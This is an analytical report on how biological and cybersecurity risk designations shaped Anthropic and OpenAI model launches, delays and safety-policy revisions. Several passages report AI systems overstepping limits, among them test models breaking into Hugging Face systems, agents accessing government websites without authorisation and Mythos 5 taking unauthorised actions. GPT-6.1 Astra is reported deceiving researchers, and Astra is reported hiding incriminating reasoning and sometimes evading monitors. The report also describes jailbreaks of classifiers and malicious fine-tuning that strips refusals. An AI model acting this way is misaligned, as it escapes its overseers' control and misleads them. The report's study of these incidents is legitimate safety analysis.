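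In Anthropic's own apps, however, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the programming tool Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log. Evaluators had to search those logs to learn which model had done each task. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises scientists to record the exact model, the time and any switch to another model, because otherwise nobody can reproduce the work.

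### Narrow and broad protections

Whether a model was CB-1 mattered less to biologists than whether it had Anthropic's basic (narrow) or expanded (broad) safeguards, since CB-1 models could have either set.

| | Narrow protections | Broad protections |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 |
| Main worry | Amateurs making known weapons | Also skilled, well-funded groups doing dangerous research |
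| What the filters target | Help with making weapons | The same, plus dual-use biology research |

Test results help explain why Anthropic extended the broad set to Opus 5.5. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on a protein-design test reported on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to vetted users, scored 79.1%.

As a result, biologists without special access seem to have received no stronger model for dual-use research by the time Fable 5.2 came out, 108 days after Opus 5, while other customers had received three stronger models. Opus 5 was still the strongest Claude model for that research under the narrow protections because Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 no higher on the skills needed for novel weapons.

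Scientists in other fields probably lost much less. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents on research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2, the same model offered to vetted users, scored 75.3%. Anthropic estimated a standard error of about four points for its earlier runs of this test, so the 0.7-point gap is too small to mean much.

### What users reported

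Complaints began the morning after the launch. Journalists at The Verge and Business Insider found that Fable 5 passed the question "What are mitochondria" to Opus 4.8, along with questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and basic cancer mechanisms, according to the online magazine Silicon Canals. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that the classifier was firing in Claude Code on almost the first turn of new sessions. Silicon Canals got one number backwards, quoting Anthropic as saying that the classifiers trigger in more than 95% of sessions, but the examples fit Anthropic's admission that it had blocked nearly all biology.

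Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users had seen harmless requests trigger the filters and that some sessions had stopped mid-task. After the August update, one observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

Some customers considered leaving. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). He was talking about safeguards in general, not biological ones specifically, and Anthropic's cybersecurity filters were also unpopular. Anthropic expected its September changes to cut cybersecurity interventions in Claude Code by about 60% per session.

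All of this evidence is anecdotal except for Anthropic's own percentages. Measuring the burden on biologists would require knowing what share of legitimate biology requests the filters divert, how often the substitute's answer is good enough, and how much work people abandon or take to another company's model. Anthropic's figures of under 5% and 85% don't measure any of these. There is even less evidence for OpenAI, although the company acknowledges in its help page, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers".

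Users also gave up some privacy. To use Fable 5 at launch, they had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days so that it could look for misuse. This was a problem for businesses whose contracts rule out any retention. In September, Anthropic allowed eligible customers to use Fable without retention while it finished a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure.

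### One model in two forms

Because classifiers sit outside the model, Anthropic could give Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government.

Biologists had to wait longer for a version they could use for research tasks. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented results that the company's own researchers had obtained with Mythos and Opus models, and acknowledged that the company was blocking life-science research tasks in its most capable model. By 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program. The programme was invitation-only at first, and Mythos 5.1 was open only to some US organisations. By the time Mythos 5.2 came out, researchers could apply.

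Participants get filters designed for professional research, and the other safeguards stay on. The programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models, which suggests that even the narrow protections hinder some legitimate work.

OpenAI's special access programme lets selected institutions that already have a service agreement get fuller answers on dual-use topics, but no help with weapons. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and what they plan to do, and continues to monitor them for abuse.

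In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life-science research (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind*). Axios reported in *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) that the first customers included Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific. Applicants had to be working to improve human health, doing legitimate research and maintaining strong security. By November, OpenAI had published a system card addendum for a successor, GPT-Rosalind-6.

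This vetting favours large organisations, which have security staff, compliance offices and account managers. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Mythos the rise of AGI*, objected that biology "should not be limited to the companies that can pay for it" and argued that wider access could help people with rare diseases. Neither programme lists payment as a condition, but a small laboratory or an independent researcher would find it hard to meet OpenAI's requirement of an existing service agreement.

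Axios noted in its report on GPT-Rosalind that more than 100 researchers had called for stricter controls on the sensitive biological data used to train AI systems.

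## Which launches were delayed or held back, and for what reason?

From July 2025 to early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI delayed, restricted or suspended at least seven releases. Most of the reasons involved hacking ability, models that acted without permission, or demands from the US government. Biological risk was clearly a factor in only one case, an OpenAI model that anyone could download.

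### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI runs most of its models on its own servers, and customers reach them through an app or a programming interface. In 2025 it also prepared gpt-oss, an open-weight model that people could download and run on their own computers.

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss twice. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* describes the first postponement, in June, when chief executive Sam Altman hinted at an "unexpected and quite amazing" research result that he never explained. Altman announced the second on Friday 11 July, writing that the company had planned to launch the model the following week but needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas".

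OpenAI delayed the release of an open-weight model over safety concerns and did not know how long the delay would last, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, said the company could not retire the model after release, as it can with a hosted one.

OpenAI launched its open model on 5 August, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*. The original plan implied a date between 14 and 18 July, so the second postponement delayed the launch by 18 to 22 days.

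OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, its first model with a High designation in biology, on 17 July, the week gpt-oss had been due. OpenAI could not rule out that the agent was dangerous, so it added safeguards before the launch. It could not do the same for gpt-oss, because most of the safeguards depend on OpenAI running the model itself.

| Safeguard | On a hosted model | After someone downloads the weights |
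|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Part of the model | Still present, but more training can remove it |
| Classifiers | Screen requests and answers | The user can leave them out |
| Account monitoring and bans | OpenAI can spot misuse and cut off the user | OpenAI sees no conversations and has no account to ban |
| Fixes for new jailbreaks | Reach every user at once | Do not reach existing copies |
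| Weight security | Stops thieves from running the model without safeguards | Irrelevant, because the weights are public |

A precautionary designation would therefore have blocked the release. To publish the weights, OpenAI needed evidence that the model stayed below High even after a skilled attacker had modified it.

### The worst-case tests behind the release

OpenAI looked for that evidence by acting as an attacker would. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models further, first to stop refusing dangerous requests and then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They call this method malicious fine-tuning.

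The imagined attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a model of this quality from scratch. The extra training cut refusals to nearly zero without harming the model's general abilities, which confirms that refusal training alone cannot protect published weights.

In biology, the retrained model scored below OpenAI's o3 on every internal test except one, where it was one point ahead. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had trained it specifically for that. On four other tests by SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing. Its hacking scores were also below o3's overall.

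OpenAI had already rated o3 below High. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

The company also asked whether the release would increase the overall danger from open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available. They did not give the other open-weight models the same hostile training, so the comparison understates how dangerous those models could become.

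The researchers also tested whether limiting biology training data gave gpt-oss more permanent protection. Before training the model, OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biology material and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. If this had worked well, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology than o4-mini, a similar model that had seen the full amount. The two scored about the same, so the reduction did not give OpenAI a safeguard that would last after the model was published.

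The tests are good evidence about what an attacker could add to the model. They are weaker evidence about the threshold itself, because they were benchmarks and did not measure how much the model helped real novices. They also rely heavily on o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in April. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence that it was dangerous. The gpt-oss result therefore depends on OpenAI's judgement about where to draw the line between the two.

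The researchers gave no dates for the tests, and Altman did not say which risks he meant, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the three weeks was spent on biological risks.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to invited organisations, for defensive cybersecurity work. Axios reported that the company thought the model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model of this class available to the public, 63 days later, on 9 June.

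The restriction could have delayed public access by at most those 63 days. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as updates to Mythos Preview. Anthropic would have needed some of the time to finish and test the new version whether or not it had restricted Mythos Preview. It also kept releasing weaker models to everyone in the meantime, including Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May.

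Anthropic's actions during the wait suggest that cybersecurity was the bottleneck. In the month before Fable 5 came out, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many more harmless requests than in any earlier launch.

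Anthropic had to prepare biological safeguards for Fable 5 as well, although it saved time by launching with a broad filter. That work may still have taken part of the 63 days, but Anthropic has not published a schedule showing how much.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5, the less restricted version. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. This included foreigners on Anthropic's own staff (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

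The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic examined the report and argued that it did not justify the alarm. In its tests, less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic had accepted a similar trade-off in biology when it launched Fable 5.

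On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The suspension came after the launch, so it does not lengthen the gap between launch dates unless Fable 5's launch is dated from its return.

The fullest account of these events is Anthropic's own, and the company has an interest in making the flaw look minor. However, Anthropic says the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

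The disagreement arose partly because there was no shared scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun to draft one. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on the day the government partly restored Mythos 5. The company had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand, and says it limited the launch at the government's request. It also told the government which partners were taking part. General release followed on 9 July, 13 days later.

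TechSpot (2026), summarising a report by The Information, attributes the request to concerns at the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House. The administration reportedly wanted US intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the models. Altman told his staff that the administration would approve customers one by one.

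OpenAI complied with the government's request but objected publicly, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It argued that the restriction kept the best tools from users. Although the request was not an order, OpenAI had good reason to agree, because the government had ordered Anthropic to take a model off the market two weeks earlier.

Customers waited an extra 13 days, but the delay was useful to OpenAI because outside red-teamers were still testing the models when the preview began. Without the request, OpenAI would probably have released GPT-5.6 to everyone before that testing was finished.

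All three GPT-5.6 models were designated High in biology, but neither OpenAI nor TechSpot links the request to that designation. The cyber director's office was involved, which suggests that hacking was the main worry, although the aim of spotting threats early could also cover biology.

### GPT-6 Astra

The delay to GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a designation slowing a launch, and the designation concerned cybersecurity. The delay began with an accident in July 2026, when several other OpenAI models in an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of this only about a week later.

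This was a loss of control, in which an AI system takes harmful actions that nobody asked for and its developer does not stop it in time. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks. The pause included some of Astra's training. OpenAI used the time to isolate its test environments and extend its monitoring.

A second problem followed within weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human help:

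- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-protected real-world systems
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal

OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet its tighter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) broke the news that day and quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release.

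On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold and that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company had also postponed its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first time it had designated any model at that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In tests by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also judged its new safeguards sufficient for release.

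### How long was Astra late?

OpenAI delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks", according to a spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), but it has never given the exact number. The spokesperson said that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe. These reasons correspond to loss of control and cybersecurity, and OpenAI did not say how many weeks each accounted for.

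The launch came on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. Those 27 days don't measure the delay, because OpenAI also launched ChatGPT agent about four weeks after its June 2025 warning about biology, with no known delay. The gap since GPT-5.6 is a better guide. It was about two weeks longer than OpenAI's median gap between launches, but the company's gaps vary by more than that.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, first to organisations in one of its access programmes and then, over the next days, to paying users and developers. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure.

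Astra's safeguards were stronger than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

OpenAI also released Astra with a known weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The delay ended once OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable.

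### Why a cybersecurity designation cost weeks

OpenAI said its August 2026 notice applied the same principle as its June 2025 biology warning. In both cases it acted because it could not rule out a dangerous capability. The results differed because the safeguards for a model at the High level in biology were nearly ready in 2025, while those for a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity were not ready in August 2026.

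The two risks also arise at different times. A chatbot that can help an amateur make a weapon is dangerous mainly because of the people who use it, so its safeguards only have to be ready by launch. A model that can break into other companies' systems is already dangerous during training. The Hugging Face incident happened inside OpenAI's research environment, and the company believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it.

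Safety work on that kind of risk must be finished before training starts. In the scheduling model for launches, this removes most of the time saved by doing tasks in parallel. The safety work also takes computing power on an ongoing basis. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the training pauses

OpenAI planned to follow Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, it confirmed that it was holding the model back. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

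Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, adds that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had gone beyond the tasks they gave it. Gangwar describes the launch as cancelled, while NPR describes it as delayed. "Cancelled" seems more accurate, because OpenAI's next flagship was GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers waited roughly a month longer for an upgrade than OpenAI had intended.

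Both companies also paused training that year, which can delay a launch months later. OpenAI paused training again in the week before it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

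Anthropic disclosed its training pause the same week it launched Fable 5.1. A company can keep launching finished models while it pauses training on the next one, so the pause may not delay launches for some time, or at all if the company catches up.

In the most recent case, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company's next model would be delayed by at least six weeks, until 11 January 2027 or later. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security by January.

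Johnson describes a delay to the model's release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay to its training and reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. If ABC News is right, the launch could slip by more than six weeks or by less, depending on how much of the remaining work Anthropic can do during the delay.

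### The delays by cause

| Main cause | Release | What happened | Length | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and cybersecurity | gpt-oss, open-weight | Launch moved from mid-July to 5 August 2025 | 18 to 22 days | OpenAI |
| Cybersecurity | Claude Mythos Preview | Invitation only from 7 April 2026; public successor on 9 June | 63 days at most | Anthropic |
| Cybersecurity and loss of control | GPT-6 Astra | Launch slipped to 3 September 2026 | "A certain number of weeks" | OpenAI |
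| Loss of control | GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026, then dropped | About a month until GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI |
| Loss of control, as a precaution | Anthropic's next model | On hold from 30 November 2026 | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Government order | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Suspended from 12 June to 1 July 2026 | 19 days | US government |
| Government request | GPT-5.6 | Selected partners only from 26 June to 9 July 2026 | 13 days | OpenAI, at the US government's request |

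Cybersecurity was also the reason for the government's order, and probably for its request. That makes it a factor in five of the seven cases, compared with three for loss of control and one for biology.

None of the seven launches was delayed or held back because of a biological designation on a hosted model. The gpt-oss delay involved biology, but OpenAI used the time to establish that the model did not need a designation. Biological risk explains some restrictions on hosted models, such as the vetting of GPT-Rosalind's customers and biologists' wait for full use of Anthropic's strongest model. Those restrictions limited who could use a model, or for what, but did not change any launch date.

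The count covers only delays that became public, and each of the seven did so in an obvious way. OpenAI missed the rough release date it had announced for gpt-oss. Reporters learned about the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers could see when a model was open only to invited partners or was no longer available. The companies announced the other two delays.

Biological safeguards could easily have delayed a launch without the public knowing. Neither company usually names a launch date far in advance, so either could spend an extra two weeks improving a biology classifier and then announce the model as if it were on time.

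The companies' silence about biology-related delays is slightly better evidence that none occurred in 2026 than in 2025. Nolan observed that by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. A company that had held back a model over biology would therefore have had a reason to publicise it. That incentive was weaker in 2025, when both companies made their first biological designations, and an unannounced delay to Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5 would have left no public trace.

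## Does a designation that rarely delays a launch still act as a brake?

As far as outsiders know, no biological designation on a hosted model has delayed a launch. People disagree about what that means. Critics argue that the companies promised to stop when their safeguards were not ready and have been giving up that promise. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies make safeguards a condition of launch, so by their own terms a model that launches on schedule with working safeguards is a success. Anthropic also argues that its policy pushes the company to build safeguards well before a model needs them, an effect that release dates would not show.

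These views are partly compatible. A company could prepare well for one level of risk while weakening its promises about the next.

### Have designations become routine?

The critics' best evidence is the policies, which the companies have rewritten several times. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the safety frameworks from all twelve developers that have published one, and compared twelve pairs of successive versions. For each of 710 commitments, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added it. A change counted only if it altered what the commitment required, such as its scope, its trigger or who had to act. Zhu then checked whether the company's changelog or announcement disclosed each change.

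Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Companies published an account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs. In those accounts, they left out 30% of the changes, and for another 34% they mentioned the commitment or its general topic but not how it had changed.

The 75% figure overstates how one-sided the trend is because it excludes 173 new commitments. If those count as strengthenings, the changes split almost evenly between strengthening and weakening, although a new commitment may be weaker than the one it replaced. Companies failed to mention weakenings about as often as strengthenings (33% and 30%). The gap is clear only if vague mentions also count as omissions, which raises the shares to 70% for weakenings and 52% for strengthenings. Language models did much of the coding, and no person checked it independently of Zhu.

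In 2026, Meta changed its framework's response to a model at the High risk level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and listed the change in its changelog. Meta can now release such a model if it has strong evidence that its safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower, even when people try to defeat them. This loosens Meta's rule, but it also brings it close to the one Anthropic and OpenAI already had for biology.

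Anthropic loosened its promise in stages. In the first RSP, from September 2023, it committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures for them. Under the October 2024 revision, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and could use faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision, where the company wrote that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

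On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic put into force another version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which narrowed the range of insiders that the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing the change. Nobody outside the company knows whether the old wording would have delayed Opus 4, but a company that writes its own requirements can change them instead of waiting until it meets them.

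### The dropped commitment to pause

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Until then, if a model in training matched one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic had promised to stop training it until that security was in place. In the new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models:

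- Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.
- Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic's own fall short of theirs.

A highly capable model is one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research. Neither promise is about biological weapons.

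Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons for the change in an announcement. Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, so its precautionary designations did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments were also moving slowly, and one company might be unable to build the safeguards that more capable models would need. In the policy itself, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, but acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

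Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In his view, the new policy contains no hard commitments. The company publishes arguments that its models are safe and also decides what counts as a good argument.

The criticism grew when Anthropic went public. On 18 November 2026, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a joint statement by people who disagree about most other questions in AI. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for faster AI development. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin,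 2026) lists the dropped commitment to pause among the Center's charges. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

Anthropic explained the removal of the pause at length, but it made some of the other changes more quietly. It did not publish a marked-up copy of the February revision, though it has done so for each version since. Zhu found that Anthropic's account of the revision left out 27 of the 86 changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

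Anthropic had already answered similar criticism. In September a spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed the policy change among his complaints. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the change on the grounds that the company needed flexibility. He also argued that Anthropic's costly safety measures, including its biological safeguards, far outweighed Calvin's complaints, and that other companies are much more likely to copy a developer at the frontier.

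The critics are right that Anthropic now promises less, but this does not explain why biological designations have rarely delayed launches. The old commitment was in force for the first nine months of designations, when Anthropic launched six designated models with no known delay. The rules for known biological weapons also changed least under the new policy. Anthropic still commits, whatever its competitors do, to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on models that could help an amateur make such a weapon.

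The loosening could matter more for novel weapons. For these, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt safeguards that even well-funded expert teams would be unlikely to get around reliably, along with security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Its plan for itself in version 3.0 is more modest, and would apply protections of ASL-3 strength to a wider range of uses. Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 already have these wider protections. If that plan still holds, Anthropic could designate its next model CB-2 without having much left to build, which a critic would attribute to an easy target and Anthropic could attribute to good preparation.

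### Was a launch on schedule always the aim?

Neither company promised that a designation at these levels would delay a launch. Anthropic described the RSP as a set of "conditional, or if-then, commitments", and even its 2023 promise to pause applied only when safeguards were lagging behind. The Preparedness Framework likewise lets OpenAI release a High model as soon as its safeguards are good enough.

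A safeguard requirement restrains a company only if the company could fail to meet it and would then delay the launch. That depends on whether the safeguards work and who decides whether they do.

Some of the evidence about the safeguards is encouraging. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated system for attacking its own biological weapons classifiers and compared it with bug bounty participants. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic has also given government testers direct access to classifier scores, which helps them refine their attacks, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

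The automated results also suggest that the bug bounties missed many weaknesses. A classifier that holds up against human testers for months is less reassuring if an automated system can outperform them in two days, and an attacker might build a similar system. Anthropic can now find such weaknesses sooner, but that helps only if it leaves time to fix them before a launch.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. This is closer to real-world evidence, and it shows that the safeguards catch some people, but not what share. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found important gaps in the evidence on how well AI safeguards work in practice, partly because companies replace their models too quickly for anyone to study the safeguards under realistic conditions.

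The worst known lapse came from a setting meant only for internal use, not from a jailbreak. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 contractors generated around 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models without biological filters, because the setting had switched off both blocking and logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even the amateurs whom the CB-1 safeguards are meant to stop.

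The lapse undermines the claim that launching with safeguards in place is enough, because the safeguards did not cover everyone who had access. It does not mean that any contractor misused a model. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its own risk report.

### Safeguards or limited ability?

Risk can also be low for reasons other than safeguards. In October 2026 METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The review did not cover biological misuse. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It also found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk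 Report* had concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk from automated research.

An on-schedule launch is evidence of good biological safeguards only for known weapons, where Anthropic relies on the safeguards to keep the risk low. For novel weapons, Anthropic relies partly on the models' weaknesses, so a launch may be on schedule because the model isn't good enough yet to cause the harm. That protection will disappear as models improve.

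The companies also judge their own compliance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%. Companies often used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, and many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

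California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds some outside pressure. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what legally counts as a violation. The law may also encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic now publishes many of its goals in a separate, non-binding Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Mowshowitz wondered whether it did this to avoid breaking state laws.

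### Did the designations do their work earlier?

Anthropic hoped the RSP would be an "internal forcing function", a rule that makes staff treat safeguards as a launch requirement and so finish them sooner. It believes this worked, and says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard. Its early work on the ASL-3 protections, before it was sure any model needed them, fits this account.

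Testing this claim would require knowing what the companies would have built without designations. We cannot observe what Anthropic would have done without an RSP, so the evidence is indirect.

It is hard to see who else would have asked for the classifiers, since most customers gain nothing from a biology filter, which uses computing power and annoys scientists. A company focused only on next quarter's sales would probably have put this work off. Anthropic's account is also more credible because it appears beside a list of the RSP's failures. Stelling and colleagues, writing from outside the company, reached a similar view, suggesting that current frameworks may work better as internal tools for companies than as a way to hold them to account.

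But companies have other reasons to build safeguards, including fear of a disaster, bad publicity and new laws. Bengio and colleagues report that Google DeepMind strengthened its protections in 2025 for the same precautionary reason as Anthropic and OpenAI. All three companies had frameworks, which may have prompted the stronger protections, but they also had very capable models and were seeing similar test results, which could have had the same effect.

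Companies with weaker safety practices don't provide a clean comparison either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. But xAI has published a safety framework and revised it four times, so having a framework is not enough to pass. The grades also cover safety in general, so they don't show which biological safeguards each company built.

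Anthropic has also gone beyond what its designations require by giving Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 broader protections than its other CB-1 models, based on its own view of the threat. It did this after dropping its commitment to pause, which suggests that the safeguards no longer depended on the possibility of a pause, if they ever had.

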